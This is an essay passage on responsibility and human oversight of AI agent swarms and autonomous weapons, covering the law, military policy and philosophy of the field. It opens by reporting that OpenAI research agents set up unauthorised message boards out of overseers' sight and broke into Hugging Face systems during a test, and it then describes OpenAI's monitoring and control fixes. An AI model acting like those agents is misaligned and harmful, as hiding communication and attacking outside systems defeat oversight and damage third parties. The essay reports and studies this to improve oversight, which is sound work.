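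OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events. Its scale was new, but the agents had behaved in similar ways before. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

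### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the shared store from the research environment. It now requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and says it is extending the monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It is also adding training on how agents should treat messages from unverified sources, and writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can halt a run.

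The most important change for supervision is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the agents' activity if they cannot establish that an alarm is false within 30 minutes of being notified. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. Under the new procedure, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

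As of late August, the evidence that these changes work came from OpenAI's own tests. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record tested.

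These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests after learning what the agents had done, and METR's agreement did not allow it to assess the remedies. OpenAI's report also gives no false-alarm rate for the new monitoring, so it is unclear how often the 30-minute rule would interrupt harmless research.

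## Who is responsible for what a subordinate agent does

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and no single employee made all the decisions that allowed it. A smaller, invented case makes it easier to think about who should be held responsible for such harm.

A company stores patient records for dental practices. Its operations manager asks a lead agent to clear out the customers who have left. The lead agent could check the billing system for ended contracts, but it instead counts every practice that has not logged in for 90 days as gone, and starts twenty workers with that rule. One practice has closed for building work but still pays its fees, and a worker issues a command to permanently delete its records. Each command waits ten seconds before it runs, so that the manager or a monitor agent can cancel it. The monitor raises no alarm because the worker has permission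 to delete accounts, and the records are deleted. An engineer chose these permissions and the monitor's rules months earlier.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have stopped | What it was authorised to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Which customers she meant, but not the 90-day rule | The task before it began, and any command she noticed within ten seconds | Close the accounts of customers who had left |
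| Lead agent | Her request; it had access to the contracts but did not check them | The worker, at any time | Start workers and pass on its permission to delete |
| Worker | The 90-day rule and the login dates | Its own command | Delete accounts |
| Monitor agent | The command and the worker's permissions, but not the manager's request | The command, within ten seconds | Block commands that exceed a worker's permissions |
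| Engineer | That deletion was permanent and that the lead agent could delegate it | All permanent deletions, when setting up the system | Set permissions and the monitor's rules |

For the agents, "knew" means only that they had the information as input. The worker could have prevented the loss most directly, but nothing in its data showed that the deletion was wrong. The engineer knew nothing about this practice but could have saved its records with one setting, such as a 30-day period for restoring deleted accounts. An agent cannot compensate the practice, so a person or a company has to pay, but it is harder to settle whether anyone also deserves blame.

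### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some harms nobody does. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that does not. The manual gives the operator control by telling her what the machine will do. Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement, for the following reasons:

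1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. Programmers are losing control of what they make. They can read and correct each line of an ordinary program, but can only test a neural network from the outside.
3. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour after it leaves the manufacturer.
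4. A machine that has to adapt must learn while it works, so it will also make mistakes while it works.
5. Human supervision is often impossible or too expensive, because the machine has better information or handles too much too quickly.
6. Society cannot do without such machines.

He gives the example of a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since the sale and that nobody could have predicted this particular failure.

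The argument only partly fits the case of the deleted records. The second premise holds because nobody wrote the 90-day rule into the lead agent's code. The third and fourth need some adjustment, since a language model's internal settings usually stay fixed while it works, but the text it reads still shapes what it does. The fifth premise is the weak one, because the deletion could have waited a day for someone to check the list of accounts, so supervision was possible and would have taken little effort.

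Matthias objects to proposals of this kind with the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He points out that nobody would need the machine if every one came with a human expert. This is a good argument against requiring human approval for every action, but it is much less convincing against requiring approval for a few actions with permanent effects.

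Others deny that there is a gap, because a person who lacks control at the moment of harm may have had it earlier, when she chose to use the machine. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as separate from the failure itself and adds that no safer lift may have been available.

It is also easy to confuse cases where no one is responsible with cases where the responsible person is hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that ascribing responsibility gets harder as systems get more complex. Good logs help with that difficulty, but they would not help with Matthias's problem, which remains even when everyone knows exactly what happened.

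A third group would fill the gap by assigning duties in advance. If the company had made the engineer responsible for ensuring that people could reverse every deletion, her omission would be a fault even though she could not have foreseen the 90-day rule. *When The AI Ghosts Start Talking To Each Other* (2026), from the law firm HCR Law, similarly advises businesses to decide before an incident who investigates unusual behaviour and who can suspend a system. But a duty helps only if its holder has the time, information and authority to carry it out, because otherwise assigning it only determines who will be blamed.

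Compensation is simpler, because an insurer could pay the dental practice without anyone deciding who was to blame. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

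One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot returned control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. At very steep angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots.

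In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. According to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

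The pilots mishandled the stall, and there were concerns that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Elish argues that these operators' mistakes drew attention away from people with as much control or more, such as the designers and managers. A few well-known accidents cannot show how common this is, and Elish writes about public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because its software indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had. The manufacturer was blamed instead of the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had already identified the fault when the story became public. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes news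 immediately and she appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

The manager of the dental-records company is in that position. Suppose each of her twenty workers issues a command every two seconds, and each command waits on her console for ten seconds. Ten new commands would arrive every second, the console would always show about a hundred, and she would have a tenth of a second to read each one. Yet the log would show that the fatal command was on her screen for ten seconds and that she did not cancel it, and the company could truthfully tell the dental practice that a human was supervising the agents.

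She was on the loop in name only, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing that command. She may still bear some responsibility for a vague request, since she had plenty of time to improve it. Blaming her only for the missed command would mean judging her by her last chance to act, as the Army board judged Patriot's tactical director.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out what meaningful human control requires beyond having a person in the loop. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but intend it to apply more widely. It has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

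A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to changes in the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and in the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failed tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

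The 90-day rule makes the same kind of mistake, because it follows logins instead of contracts:

| Practice | Logged in recently | No login for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Still a customer | Keeps its records, correctly | Loses its records, wrongly |
| Has left | Keeps its records, wrongly | Loses its records, correctly |

Most practices probably belong in the two correct cells, so the agents could do many clean-ups before anyone noticed the problem. The engineer could find it in minutes by creating four test accounts, one for each cell.

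Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracking no matter how many levels of software separate the human from the effect. Tracking can hold across two levels of agents, but testing each level separately would not show that it does. The worker followed the lead agent's rule perfectly and the monitor applied the engineer's rule perfectly, but the manager's reason was already lost when the lead agent wrote its instructions. The test therefore has to start with her request and end with the deletion. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so the company would have to repeat the test and decide how many errors it can accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for such a threshold.

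A system can meet the condition without following the reasons of its immediate user. If the engineer had blocked all permanent deletions because medical records are valuable, the agents could have been under meaningful human control even while refusing the manager's order. Meeting the condition also doesn't make a system good, since the reasons it tracks may be bad.

The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one human involved in the system's design or operation. Baum and colleagues' summary of the condition adds that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

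Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the responsibility of pilots, who usually defer to automatic collision avoidance in an emergency. A pilot should check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but did not, an accident may trace back to that failure. If he was not at fault, it may trace back to the designers or others who prepared the aircraft.

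Two levels of agents weaken tracing more than tracking. The log shows a causal path from the manager's request through the lead agent and the worker to the deletion. But the manager did not understand how the lead agent would interpret her words, and the engineer did not know what she would ask. Each had only part of the understanding that the tracing condition requires of one person. The manager also could not inspect the worker in advance, because the lead agent created it during the task. At most, she could have checked which permissions the lead agent could give a worker. To meet the condition, the company would need someone who understands both the customers and the permissions, and who can refuse to let the agents start.

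### Commanders and employers

Armies and companies have long had to decide when a superior answers for a subordinate. Under command responsibility, a military superior can be criminally liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Under employer liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The details vary between legal systems.

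By analogy with command responsibility, the manager would be at fault only if she had some warning, because otherwise it would be hard to say that she should have known about the problem. If an earlier clean-up had also removed a paying customer, she should have known that the lead agent misjudged who had left, and should have corrected it before using it again.

The analogy with command responsibility is weaker for punishment. A commander who punishes a soldier condemns the crime and deters other soldiers. The manager can withdraw the agent's permissions, correct its instructions and report the loss, which may prevent a repeat, but she cannot punish the agent. Command responsibility also applies only if the subordinate committed a crime, which normally requires a guilty state of mind that the law does not recognise in software. A version for agents would have to cover harm that would be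 a crime if a person had caused it knowingly.

A further problem is that a company could reduce what its managers "should have known" by adding layers of software. In an army, the officers between the general and the soldier have their own duties to prevent and report crimes, and a court can punish them for keeping silent. In the invented case, the lead agent and the monitor hold those positions, but neither can be tried, and the manager knows only what they pass on.

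One way to prevent this would be to say that the human should have known whatever was in a monitor's records, if she had a reasonable way of getting it. The July attack shows why this matters even when the people in the middle are human, because what some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board did not reach the leaders in charge of the response in time. Under a "should have known" standard, an investigator would ask whether the company had a reasonable way to pass such warnings up.

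Employer liability is better suited to chains of command that include a machine. The dental practice would not have to prove which agent or person misunderstood the request, because the company would pay either way. The company profits from the agents and can change how they work, so it also has a reason to prevent the next loss.

This model has its own gaps when the subordinate is software. The employer normally pays only if the employee did something wrongful, such as acting carelessly, and courts would have to decide what counts as carelessness in an agent. They could ask what a careful employee with the same information would have done, which is probably to check the contracts.

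Employers are also usually not liable for what employees do purely for their own purposes. If courts applied that limit to agents, a company could argue that agents that attacked a stranger's computers to cheat on a test were acting outside their work. If that argument succeeded, victims would lose protection in the most serious cases. A better rule might make the company liable for any harm its agents cause with the access and computing power it gave them.

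An employee who fears losing her job has a personal reason to be careful, but an agent has no wages or career to lose. Deterrence therefore has to work entirely through the company, which may decide that occasional damages cost less than better safeguards. The two models can complement each other. The company would compensate the practice in every case, and individuals would face blame only if they ignored a warning or neglected a duty they could have carried out.

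### Answering for the preparation

Baum and colleagues move the supervisor's main duty to before the action. The instructions that they want people to write in advance, and to revise after inspecting the agent's work, form what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the dental records might read:

- **Purpose:** close the accounts of practices whose contracts have ended.
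- **Boundaries:** never delete patient records permanently.
- **Considerations:** keeping a patient's records matters more than saving storage space.
- **Escalation:** ask a person if a practice's contract and its logins point in different directions.

They call this anticipatory oversight. It supplements vetoes and approvals, because the agenda also specifies when the agent must involve a person. It can also deal with harm that no single action reveals. In one of their examples, an agent manages a research leader's calendar and declines meetings, each time for a good reason. Over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students who need supervision. Someone reviewing each refusal separately would probably have approved them all.

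The person who sets the agenda must then answer for harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong. Answering means giving reasons. The manager could justify her agenda by showing that it was adequate, or excuse a flaw in it by showing that she could not reasonably have known better. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither. The dental practice can demand her reasons even if nobody can reconstruct why the lead agent chose the 90-day rule.

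The philosopher David Shoemaker would object to holding the manager answerable for harm that she could not have foreseen. In his view, people are answerable for an act only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. This reply works for the deleted records, because a manager can guard against data loss without predicting the rule that will cause it. It works less well for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

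On Baum and colleagues' account, several parties may have to answer at once. If the agenda was sound but the agent did not follow it, the company that supplied the agent must answer for that, and the manager still has to answer to the practice. They reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity, under which each party's share shrinks as more parties join. They therefore expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, though they leave open who should pay.

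The hardest objection for them to answer is that all this may create only an illusion of control. A company can write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the reports without changing anything its agents do. Holding the manager responsible even when she is not at fault could then make matters worse, because she would be even easier to blame once she had signed the agenda. She would again be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for actions she had little control over.

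Baum and colleagues concede that none of their requirements prevents the illusion of oversight, but argue that the requirements make it easier to recognise. Overseeing a system only as a formality does not fulfil the duty, and they want deployment of a high-risk system to wait until someone can genuinely oversee it. They suspect that current agents do not yet meet their standard. But the manager may not have the authority to delay deployment. If her employer chose the agents, wrote most of the agenda and gave her no time for inspections, the employer should answer for those choices.

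Their account also covers only one person who supervises one or more agents. It leaves for later work the cases, such as swarms, in which responsibility spreads across interactions among agents. In the invented case, the agenda would have to pass through the lead agent, which might shorten it as it shortened the original request. To check, the manager could change the agenda so that practices closed for building work lose access but keep their records, then rerun the test on the four test accounts. If a worker still deletes the records, the agenda does not control the workers, and she should not have to sign for what they do.

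## What law and military policy require of human supervisors

Governments have begun to specify what human supervisors must be able to do. US military policy applies to the designers and commanders of weapons. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that build and use certain civilian systems, and a Californian law bars defendants from using a particular defense in court. Few of these rules require a person to approve each action.

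### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, the Pentagon issued it in November 2012. A revision in January 2023 left its core unchanged, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports. The directive classifies weapons mainly by what their operators do:

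- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human input.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

These correspond roughly to having a human in, out of and on the loop, and the directive permits all three. It requires every such weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment here means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander can exercise it by putting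 a Patriot battery in automatic mode because there are many incoming missiles, without approving any individual launch.

The directive is stricter about procedure. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against very fast attacks are exempt from this review. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get operator input. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so a military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would fall outside it.

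President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Senator Gallego (2026) had asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are one reason he might worry about friendly fire.

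The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify who does the monitoring, so a monitor agent might do some of it. But the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals and keeps commanders accountable at every level. A software agent that assigns targets to other agents would not be part of that chain, and a person above it would have to answer for its choices.

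In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon foresees in the doctrine a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive does not require this, so a later official could take the human out of the loop and still comply with it.

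Monitoring also requires people to do it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials building ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but supervision is easier to design in early than to add later.

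### Whether approving a mission approves each attack

Suppose a commander sends forty armed drones to destroy radar vehicles in a square of farmland five kilometres wide. She expects about six vehicles and few civilians, and gives the drones two hours. The drones decide among themselves which one attacks which vehicle. The law of armed conflict requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. It is unsettled whether her initial decision meets these requirements for every strike.

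One view is that the whole mission counts as a single attack, because the supervisor chose the type of target, the area and the time, much as an artillery officer approves a barrage without approving each shell. The opposing view is that each strike is a separate attack, because the relevant facts can differ from one vehicle to the next. If a radar vehicle parks beside a school, for example, nobody has weighed that strike against the lives of the children inside.

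The directive's categories help only a little. If the commander has seen and selected six vehicles, they are probably a specific group of targets, and the swarm is semi-autonomous even though the drones decide which of them attacks which vehicle. If she authorises attacks on any radar vehicle that turns up, she has described a kind of target without selecting one. The swarm is then probably an autonomous weapon, which needs the senior review but not her approval of each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

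A swarm can also divide a single attack among several machines. One drone detects a vehicle, a program on another chooses it, and a third fires. If officials reviewed each machine separately, they might find no autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A UN group of government experts took a similar approach in September 2026. Its final report describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and components that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. That wording would probably cover the three drones as one weapon.

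The same report accepts that people can exercise control "directly or indirectly", through measures they take before or during the weapon's use. Approving a mission could therefore count as control, provided that someone judges which measures the law requires. Under a cautious reading, the approval would cover a strike only while the facts behind it still hold. The commander judged strikes on open farmland, so her approval would not extend to the vehicle beside the school. The drones would have to hold fire or ask her, which they could do only if they recognised the school.

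Some facts concern the swarm as a whole, such as how many strikes it has made. Suppose a commander accepts the risk to civilians from six strikes but no more, and each of forty drones carries one missile. While the radio works, the drones can keep a shared count and stop at six. If jamming cuts them off from one another before the first strike, no drone learns of the others' strikes, and all forty could fire. The designer can prevent this by giving only six drones firing permission before launch. This enforces the limit without radio, but the drones that find vehicles may not be the ones with permission to fire.

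### What states decided in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether to add specific rules and make them binding. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can hold up an agreement.

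- About 100 countries want binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its official Cordula Droege says in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.
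- Campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out.

The experts' report of September 2026 listed elements for a possible agreement. The group adopted the list by consensus but did not decide the agreement's legal form. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly supported a call to negotiate an instrument. The convention's five-yearly review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November.

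The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said states will write a text first and then decide whether all, part or none of it binds them (Yeni Şafak, *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). Some news outlets described this as the start of formal negotiations. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding law.

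Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, as it had the outcome of the previous review conference (ICRC, 2021). The new mandate goes further than that outcome because states have now agreed to write something, but the states that oppose binding rules can block them again in 2028. Some observers suggest preparing to negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Opponents could not block a treaty negotiated this way, but they could decline to join it.

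The effect of a treaty on swarms would depend largely on how it defines "unpredictable". Nobody can predict which drone in a decentralised swarm will attack which vehicle, but the swarm may reliably stay inside its area and strike only radar vehicles. A test of each drone's movements would rule out most swarms, while a tightly limited swarm might pass a test of the effects on people and property. In its position paper of May 2021, the ICRC favours limits on the duration, area and scale of use so that people can exercise judgment over a specific attack. This is closer to judging each attack than to giving one approval for a whole campaign, but it does not define where one attack by a swarm ends and the next begins.

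### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Its Article 14, on human oversight, applies to civilian systems that the law classifies as high-risk. These include software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, so agents that decide which care homes the flood rescuers evacuate first would probably count. The agents that deleted the dental practice's records probably would not, nor would most coding agents, even though such agents can do serious damage.

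The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Article 26 then requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 lists what the system must enable these people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

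| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the lead agent may narrow a request, and can see which homes it left out |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | She does not assume that a tidy list is complete |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can tell "no residents" from "we could not check" |
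| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can send the first bus to a home that the agents ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt all the workers without leaving a home that has lost its minibus and has no replacement |

None of the clauses requires the supervisor to approve every action, so she can be on the loop if she has time to use her veto. But a supervisor with a tenth of a second for each command could hardly meet the requirement of effective oversight, even if her console had every control on the list. Clause (d) also has practical limits, because nobody can reverse an evacuation notice that a care home has already acted on. A designer who wants her to keep that power over irreversible actions has to delay them long enough for her to intervene.

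The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Until then, regulators cannot enforce Article 14, and it will remain unclear how much time and information supervisors need to oversee a system "effectively".

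### A monitor agent and a duty on people

A deployer cannot appoint a monitor agent as the overseer, because the EU AI Act reserves that role for natural persons (human beings). For the same reason, a monitor agent cannot be one of the two people who confirm a biometric match. Article 14 does not forbid the overseer from using a monitor agent, though, and it calls for providers to supply suitable tools.

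A monitor would help most with clause (a). No person can read all of a large swarm's messages, but an agent can search them for a care home that has dropped off the list. It could also help with clause (c) by marking which claims have evidence behind them. For clause (e), it could pause a dangerous action until the overseer has looked at it, giving her time to stop it.

The monitor creates a new problem under clause (b), because the overseer may come to assume that nothing is wrong whenever it raises no alarm. To understand the limits of the combined system, she would need to know how often the monitor misses harmful actions and how often it raises false alarms. She would also need access to the original records and a way to stop the agents that does not depend on the monitor.

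A company could therefore argue convincingly that a person with a tested monitor supervises a swarm better than a person alone. That argument would be weak if the supervisor only read the monitor's summaries and could not tell when they were wrong. The clauses do not settle how much monitoring the supervisor can leave to software. A practical test would be to switch the monitor off, or have it falsely report that all is well, and see whether the supervisor notices in time.

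### Rules that name agents or delegation

Singapore has addressed agents more directly in the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and decide when a person must approve an action, particularly a high-stakes or irreversible one. It also recommends that they give agents identities traceable to an accountable party and audit whether human oversight remains effective.

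That last recommendation goes further than requiring a human to be present. A company following it would have to find out whether its reviewers still catch dangerous commands after fifty harmless ones. The framework is not legally binding, though other laws on harm and data still apply.

American standards work concentrates on showing whom an agent acts for. In the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, asks how companies should identify agents, grant them authority on behalf of a user, and keep records that link an agent's actions to that authority. It proposes a project to demonstrate such methods with existing standards, including OAuth. The paper imposes no duties, and a concept paper comes well before a finished guide. If companies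 adopt the methods, an investigator could more easily follow a delegation chain, but would still have to find out whether anyone in it exercised judgment.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot raise as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the dental practice sued in California, the records company could not defend itself by arguing that its lead agent had invented the 90-day rule on its own.

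The practice would still have to prove its case, because the law does not make the company automatically liable. The company could dispute what caused the loss, or argue that the loss was not foreseeable or was somebody else's fault. Part of Matthias's responsibility gap could therefore return. His lift manufacturer could not use the lift's autonomy as a defence, but it might still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Courts will have to decide whether it is enough that a company could foresee the general kind of harm, such as an agent deleting the wrong records.

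### When an oversight rule makes things worse

All these rules assume that a suitable person with the right tools can supervise the system. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this assumption is often false. He examined 41 policies prescribing human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasized that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required meaningful human involvement.

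He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and often fail to improve the result. He also argues that the policies do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency that might otherwise have had to drop the algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

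Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency went ahead.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that adding a person can make a system worse, but they identify roles for that person beyond correcting errors. She may also give reasons to those affected, treat them with dignity, slow a process down or keep it going when the machine fails. Someone who rarely spots a wrong decision may still do these things well. They conclude that lawmakers should state which role they want a human to fill and design the whole system around it. This argument is reasonable where a person meets an applicant for benefits, but weaker for a swarm, because the supervisor's main purpose there is usually to catch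 errors and stop harm.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, shares the worry that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes keeping human overseers but having institutions check them, for example through collective decisions, limited terms and ways to challenge what they decide. This moves towards Green's position because it no longer relies on one overseer's competence and motives. However, several people can still miss the same problem, and a swarm may not leave enough time for collective decisions.

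Article 14 partly addresses Green's criticism by placing duties on the provider as well as the overseer. A system that hides its workers' actions would breach the design requirement, however attentive its supervisor was. But clause (b) requires only that the supervisor be able to remain aware of automation bias, and someone who is aware of the bias can still be affected by it.

Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet for software agents than for many government decisions. An official may never learn whether a refused parole applicant would have reoffended, but the flood rescuers can plant wrong evacuation orders in an exercise and count how many the supervisor stops. If she stops only one in ten, they should not rely on her as the safeguard. They could give her fewer decisions and more time for each, or stop the agents from sending evacuation orders.
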